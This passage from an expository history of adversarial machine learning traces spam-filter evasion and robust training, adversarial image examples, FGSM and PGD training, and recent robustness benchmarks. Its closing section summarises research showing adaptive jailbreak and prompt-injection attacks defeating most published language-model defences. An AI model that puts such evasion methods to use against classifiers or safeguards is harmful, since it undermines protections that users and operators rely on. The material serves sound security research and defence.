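Demontis and colleagues also altered an image of a handwritten 9 until the classifiers classified it as an 8. When the attacker had a limit on the summed change, and so altered a few pixels a lot, the largest-weight and octagonal penalties held up better. When the limit was on the Euclidean length of the change, and the attacker blurred many pixels slightly, the standard support vector machine and the elastic net did better. This was a single image, but the result fits the idea that no penalty is best against every attack.

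The spam experiment used filters with only 200 features, far fewer than the Hotmail filters had. Demontis and colleagues also chose each filter's settings partly by how evenly the weights were spread and how many were zero, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

The effect of sparse weights on robustness depends on the attack. Dekel and colleagues warned that sparse weights make a filter easier to defeat, but a more recent paper is titled *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025). One attacker in that paper can change every feature slightly. The relevant dual norm is then the sum of the absolute weights, and penalising that sum is the usual way to obtain sparse weights. The size of the largest weight matters more against a spammer who changes a few words completely.

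### When to use the matching penalty

A penalty has to help the filter learn from limited data as well as resist attack, so matching it to the attack isn't always best. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, studied linear classifiers that minimise a worst-case loss plus a separate penalty. They calculated the error rates exactly for artificial data with normally distributed features, in the limit of very many features and training examples.

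A classifier's error under attack has two parts. Ordinary error is the examples it gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the examples it gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary for the attacker to push them across. A penalty can reduce one part and increase the other.

In their main comparison, the attacker could change every feature by a small amount, so the matching penalty was the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty outperformed the Euclidean one most when training data was scarce and the attack was strong, mainly because it reduced the boundary error. For weak attacks, the best penalty was close to the Euclidean one, and it shifted smoothly towards the matching penalty as the attack grew stronger.

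Vilucchio and colleagues also considered features that differ in how easily an attacker can change them. Again, the matching penalty, which falls most heavily on the easily changed features, gave better robustness than the alternatives. Their exact formulas don't cover an attacker whose changes are limited by their sum across features, the closest case to a spammer who can change only a limited number of words. A cap on the largest weight probably also becomes more useful as such attacks grow, but their results don't establish this.

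### What the theory assumes about messages

The uncertainty sets in these results are symmetric and let legitimate mail move as well as spam. Allowing for movement in legitimate mail leaves the filter with a somewhat smaller margin against spammers. If only spam can move, the worst-case term belongs only in the losses of spam messages, which pushes the boundary closer to the legitimate mail. Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg filter similarly required a larger margin for spam. The boundary can't move very far in that direction, because new legitimate messages also differ from old ones, and blocking them is worse than letting spam through.

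The sets also contain messages that nobody could send, because most spam features have only two values. A spammer can only change whole words, so the smallest summed change of 1.93 for "Refinance cheap click" means at least two changes, and the spammer actually needs three. The rule can therefore understate the number of words a spammer has to change, but never overstates it.

Tanaka and colleagues describe the same problem in solar power planning and other tasks where the uncertain quantities must be positive. Standard uncertainty sets can include zero or negative values, and preparing for these makes the solution too cautious or leaves no solution. They designed a set that contains only positive values, however large the assumed uncertainty. Globerson and Roweis's deletion sets also avoid impossible messages, but they require a separate calculation for each message.

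Preparing a filter for attacks can also lower its accuracy on unaltered mail, and sometimes a linear filter can't avoid this. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites an artificial classification problem in which no linear classifier has a low error rate both with and without attacks. Nakkiran attributed the loss of accuracy to the simplicity of the classifiers, not to robust training itself. A more flexible classifier might do well in both cases.

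The same paper describes earlier work showing that, for flexible classifiers, training against small disturbances is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty related to the length of the boundary. As the disturbances shrink towards zero, this penalty selects the classifier with the shortest boundary among those with the lowest error. The penalty depends on the shape of the whole boundary, so for a neural network it is much harder to calculate than the dual norm of a single list of weights.

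## From spam filters to neural networks

A spammer who knows a linear filter's weights can tell which words to change. In a neural network, the effect of changing one feature depends on all the others, so no single list of weights shows which changes will work for every message. An attacker can instead use the gradient, which lists how quickly the score rises as each feature increases from its current value. For a linear filter, the gradient is the list of weights, whatever the message.

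### Following the gradient

Lowd and Meek's attacks worked on linear filters, and those of Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues needed either the blocked or the delivered messages to form a convex region. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out that these attacks therefore do not apply to neural networks and most other nonlinear classifiers.

Some researchers hoped nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded for only 0.025% of the files. But *Wild Patterns* explains that their attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure showed little about attacks designed for nonlinear ones.

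Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, designed such an attack. It tries to

minimise score(x), subject to distance(x, original) ≤ d

The attack takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recalculates the gradient and repeats. If it moves further than d from the original, it returns to the nearest allowed point. For a network with one layer of neurons between input and output, the chain rule gives the gradient:

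slope for feature i = output slope × Σ (weight from i to neuron k) × (slope of neuron k) × (weight from k to output)

Gradient descent can lead to a flat region where the classifier still flags the input as malicious. Biggio and colleagues therefore added an optional "mimicry" term that favors inputs that resemble known legitimate examples.

The first target was a linear support vector machine trained on 100 images to tell a handwritten 3 from a 7. The attack's changes to pixel brightness could add up to about as much as turning 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. The classifier labeled an altered 3 as a 7, although the image barely looked like a 7. With the mimicry term, the image looked like a mixture of the two digits.

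The PDF test was more realistic. The features were counts of about 100 keywords, and the attacker could only add keywords, because removing them might corrupt the file. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine with its threshold set to block 0.5% of legitimate files. The attack kept adding the most useful keyword until its count reached the maximum, much as Lowd and Meek's attacker changes only the best feature.

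A nonlinear support vector machine was somewhat harder to evade, and the neural networks seemed much more robust. But the networks' scores were nearly flat around many of the malicious files, so the attack could not use the gradient to find a direction. With the mimicry term added, the attack evaded the networks much more often.

The attacker didn't need to know the detector's weights either. Biggio and colleagues trained a copy on 100 files labelled with the detector's decisions, and attacks designed against the copy worked almost as well on the original. Lowd and Meek's attacks on spam filters had needed thousands of queries, though those filters used far more features.

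### Changes too small to see

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues arrived at a similar attack while studying what image networks learn. According to *Wild Patterns*, they expected that changing a network's output would require visible changes to the object or the background. The changes were almost invisible. They called the altered images "adversarial examples".

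Their attack looks for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length:

minimise length(r), subject to label(image + r) = chosen wrong label

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an input that would make a neural network assign it a chosen wrong label. This is Lowd and Meek's search for the minimum attack cost, with a different measure of cost. The problem can't be solved exactly for a neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label.

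"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported an adversarial example for every image tested. Changing a typical pixel by about 0.65% of its range was enough to make AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, label various photographs as ostriches. Random noise did far less damage. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after noise had made them hardly readable to people.

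Some adversarial examples also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit images. Examples made for the first network fooled the second 5.9% of the time. The rate rose to 43% when the researchers enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 of the pixel range. Random noise of that larger size fooled the network less than 3% of the time.

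### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. One early explanation had been that the networks are extremely nonlinear.

Suppose a linear classifier has n features, its weights have an average size of m, and the attacker may change every feature by at most ε. The best attack changes each feature by the full ε, in whichever direction helps. The score then moves by

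ε × Σ |wᵢ| = ε × m × n

A good-word attack on a spam filter uses the same arithmetic as an attack on an image classifier. Each change shifts the classifier's score by the size of the change times a weight, and the total shift must be large enough to cross the classifier's threshold. The spammer makes a few large changes to words with large weights, while the image attacker makes a tiny change to every pixel.

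With the toy filter's seven features, "Refinance cheap click" needs an ε of 0.47. If the filter had the same gap and average weight but 784 features, as many as a digit image has pixels, an ε of about 0.004 would be enough.

For a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss:

change = ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

This "fast gradient sign method" needs only one gradient calculation. On a maximum entropy classifier, it finds the worst possible change exactly. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and an ε of 0.25, it raised the error rate of one such classifier, trained to distinguish 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network that recognised all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The success of such a simple attack suggests that the network's response is close to linear over short distances.

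The linear view also helps explain why attacks transfer. Classifiers trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights, so a change that works on one often works on another. Lowd and Meek's spammers benefited from this similarity when they compiled useful word lists from public collections. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain every shared mistake.

They also tested a classifier that gives a confident answer only close to a typical example of a class. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. Such classifiers don't generalise well.

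### Training against the worst change

Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a network on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images, generating new adversarial images as its weights changed. Its error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise of similar size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial images. Random changes mostly cancel out, so training on them does little to prepare a network for changes that all push its output in the same direction.

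Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the general objective:

minimise over the weights: average of [maximum over allowed changes δ of loss(image + δ)]

The robust spam filters of 2006 to 2009 already had this form. The table compares how each method finds the worst change.

| Work | Classifier | Allowed changes | Finding the worst change |
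|---|---|---|---|
| Globerson and Roweis | Linear | Delete K words | Exact |
| Dekel and colleagues | Linear | Delete words up to a total value | Exact or closely approximated |
| Teo and colleagues | Linear | Any specified set | A search for each message |
| Xu and colleagues | Linear or kernel | A shared budget of movement | A formula |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Neural network | Up to ε per pixel | One gradient step |
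| Mądry and colleagues | Neural network | Up to ε per pixel | Many gradient steps |

*Wild Patterns* compares this kind of training with the filter Dalvi and colleagues built in 2004. Teo and colleagues' method is closer to it, because it repeatedly adds the most damaging versions of messages to the training problem, whereas the 2004 filter recalculated probabilities once.

Mądry and colleagues start at a random point within the allowed range and take repeated steps in the direction that raises the loss, returning to the range whenever a step leaves it. They then train the network on the resulting image. Their digit classifier was right on 98.8% of unaltered images and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%, with attacks changing each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Ordinary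 training had reached 95.2% on unaltered photographs.

Larger networks did better. Very small networks trained this way gave every image the same label, even though they were accurate after ordinary training. A boundary that lies some distance from every training image can need a more complicated shape than one that only separates the classes.

The main mathematical difference from the earlier work is that neural networks lack its guarantees. Globerson and Roweis's method computes the worst-case loss on the training messages exactly, and its training problem is convex, so a solver can find the best weights overall. With a network, training may not find the best weights, and the attack may miss the most damaging change. A theorem by Danskin justifies updating the weights using the gradient at the worst-case image, but its conditions don't hold here because the networks aren't differentiable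 everywhere and the attack is only approximate.

Mądry and colleagues offered experimental evidence instead. They started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were all similar. That makes a much worse change seem unlikely, at least for attacks that use gradients, but doesn't rule one out.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues counted 18 proposed defences that later attacks had shown to be weaker than reported.

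### Why small weights no longer guarantee a wide margin

For a linear filter, the distance from a message to the decision boundary is the gap between its score and the threshold, divided by the length of the weight vector. The last layer of a neural network is also linear, but its inputs are features computed by the earlier layers. Its weights therefore determine a margin in those features, and the earlier layers determine how much a small change to the image changes those features.

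Each layer can lengthen a change by at most some factor, and the factors multiply:

margin in the image ≥ margin in the last layer's features / product of the earlier layers' factors

If one layer can double a change and the next can triple it, a margin of 1 in the final features guarantees only a sixth of that in the image. Szegedy and colleagues calculated limits between 2.75 and 11 for AlexNet's eight main layers. Multiplied together, these limits would allow a change to grow almost 800,000-fold, though one change is unlikely to have the greatest possible effect in every layer. A small enough product would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one doesn't prove that they exist.

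A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs can lengthen a change tenfold even if every weight is 0.01. The last layer's weights alone don't show how far an image is from the boundary. If neurons pass on their weighted sums only when positive, one can double all the weights and constants in the second-to-last layer and halve the weights in the last without changing any of the network's outputs. The last layer's weights are then smaller, but every image is still the same distance from the boundary.

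Szegedy and colleagues measured the average change needed to fool digit classifiers. For linear classifiers, a much heavier penalty on squared weights raised it from 0.062 to 0.14 of the pixel range, but test error also rose from 7.4% to 20%. Networks with two hidden layers had test errors of only about 1.6%, yet changes of about 0.06 were enough to fool them.

A heavier weight penalty does not easily protect a neural network from adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues penalised the absolute weights in the first layer and found that even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too large, leaving more than 5% error on the training images. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to learn but did not improve it. They argued that such a penalty overestimates the damage an attacker can do, and that the overestimate is worse in a deep network.

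Xu and colleagues' result for kernels is likewise useful only if small changes to the input produce small changes in the features, and *Wild Patterns* points out that image networks do not meet this condition.

### Attack costs and pixel limits

In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the spammer weighs the cost of disguising a message against the value of getting it delivered. In the standard image problem, the attacker can make any change up to size ε without penalty, but no larger change. This fixed limit makes experiments easy to compare, because a small enough change leaves the true label the same. Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow and his co-authors had meant the image problem as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to others.

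But the limit is a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole image by one pixel is hard to see, yet it can change many pixel values by a lot. The limit also doesn't describe what most attackers want. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attacks by what the attacker is allowed to submit and looked for realistic examples of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A change that nobody can distinguish from the original | No compelling example found |
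| Any change that preserves the content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to avoid detection |
| Anything that looks genuine | A disguise that fools a face scanner without alarming the guards |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam or malicious software |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

A common example in papers on image defences was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could simply knock the sign over. They exempted earlier work on spam from their criticism because spammers are real attackers with an obvious motive.

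They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits an unmodified input and hopes the model misclassifies it. The 94 unaltered Ling-Spam messages that naive Bayes let through would be examples. Robust training makes this attack more likely to succeed if it reduces a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. One robust image model in their paper was worth using only if attacks of the expected kind made up at least 7.1% of its inputs.

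A classifier that withstands small changes to its input may still fail on larger changes that leave the content clear. Gilmer and colleagues drew random lines across images of digits and needed a median of six attempts to fool Mądry and colleagues' classifier.

Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with part of the argument. He thought that for security, the overall number of errors often mattered less than whether an attacker could easily find and repeat them. An ordinary test set may also differ from the inputs a model receives in use. He therefore favoured weighting accuracy with and without an attacker by how often attacks are expected.

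Researchers also disagreed about the attacker's aim. Lowd and Meek looked for the smallest change to an input that would evade the classifier, as did Szegedy and colleagues. Biggio and colleagues limited how much the input could change and looked for the version that the classifier would most confidently misclassify, because a small adjustment to the threshold can stop an input that barely evades detection.

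In the toy filter, the smallest padding that gets "Refinance cheap click" through brings its score down to −0.1, so lowering the threshold to −0.2 would block it. A spammer who can add four words would also use "Monday" and reach −0.6. *Wild Patterns* recommends using the smallest change that causes a mistake to study a model's sensitivity, and the change that causes the most confident mistake to test its security. It also recommends testing at several limits on how much the attacker can change, because the more robust of two classifiers may be less accurate when there is no attack.

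### The dispute over priority

Biggio and Roli wrote *Wild Patterns* partly to correct the idea that adversarial machine learning began in 2014, when image researchers took up the subject. They date the field to spam research from 2004, and mention a 2007 workshop and an annual meeting that had reached its tenth edition by 2017. They argue that deep learning researchers independently rediscovered known ideas, such as attacking a copy of the target and taking repeated gradient steps within a limit.

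The citations support their complaint. The 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues cites Dalvi, Lowd, Globerson, Dekel and their co-authors. Szegedy and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues, and Mądry and colleagues cite none of that work, although Mądry and colleagues trace their objective to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in the 1930s and 1940s.

Anyone who understands a word filter can see why adding twenty innocent words might fool it, and the recipient can see the words too. The discovery about images was new in an important respect, since few people expected an accurate image classifier to change its answer because of differences nobody could see. Gilmer and colleagues credit Szegedy and colleagues with this potentially surprising finding and note that much of the later research had no security motive. *Wild Patterns* also calls the near invisibility of the changes surprising.

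The two claims are compatible. Spam researchers were the first to study attackers who change inputs to fool a trained classifier, and to train classifiers against worst-case changes. Image researchers found that accurate neural networks could fail after changes too small to see. Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of these failures also applies to linear classifiers, so it connects the two lines of research.

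More recent papers often acknowledge the earlier work. *Evolutionary Adversarial Dataset Generation Uncovers Issues in XGBoost* (2026) begins its history with Dalvi and colleagues. In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang and colleagues use Graham-Cumming's 2004 attack on a spam filter as an early example.

### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Image classifiers have become more robust, but they still make many mistakes under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 robust models published up to 2024. The best model on CIFAR-10 classified 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly and 75.28% under attack. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8% against a weaker attack with the same limit on pixel changes.

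ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs with many more classes, is harder. The 30 robust models in Bunzel's comparison averaged 73.12% accuracy without an attack and 46.69% under one, even though the limit on pixel changes was half as large. In another test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports 75.0% and 53.6% for one fairly small model.

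Bunzel also found that the robust models were, on average, 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same or similar design, depending on the test. Papers on new defences rarely report this loss.

The problem is hard even to define for language models. Rando and colleagues argue that limiting attacks to small changes makes sense for images, because the change must not turn a cat into a dog. But a language model should never produce dangerous instructions, whatever the user writes, so the input has no natural limit. Successful attacks are also harder to count than misclassified images, because people disagree about which answers are harmful. Automatic searches for attacks work less well on text, and human experts often find the best ones. Rando and colleagues add that even robustness to small changes in images remains largely unsolved.

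*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences for language models. Some were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers, and others to stop models from following instructions hidden in documents or emails. Most of the original evaluations had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of them.

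One defence marks off part of the text so that the model can tell its task from untrusted material, much as Koide and colleagues did for phishing sites. Nasr and colleagues found that a fixed set of attacks succeeded against this defence as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. They did not test Koide's version, which has other safeguards, but the result is a reason for caution. A separate competition with more than 500 participants produced successful attacks in every scenario.

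Research on language model defences again has to deal with opponents who adapt. The title of Nasr and colleagues' paper, "The Attacker Moves Second", describes the order of moves in a Stackelberg game. They consider current evaluations of these defences worse at accounting for adaptive attackers than evaluations of image defences were a decade ago. Training on known attacks has the same weakness as Lowd and Meek's retraining experiment, in which the simulated spammers never searched for new words after the filter changed.

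Research on neural networks has not revived the study of attack costs to the same extent. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and ask whether a defence can be broken rather than how much work that takes. They would not call a defence secure if ordinary hardware could overcome it in a day. This standard is sensible when one successful attack could do serious harm, but an email service can accept a weaker one because it only has to make evasion cost spammers more than they earn from it.
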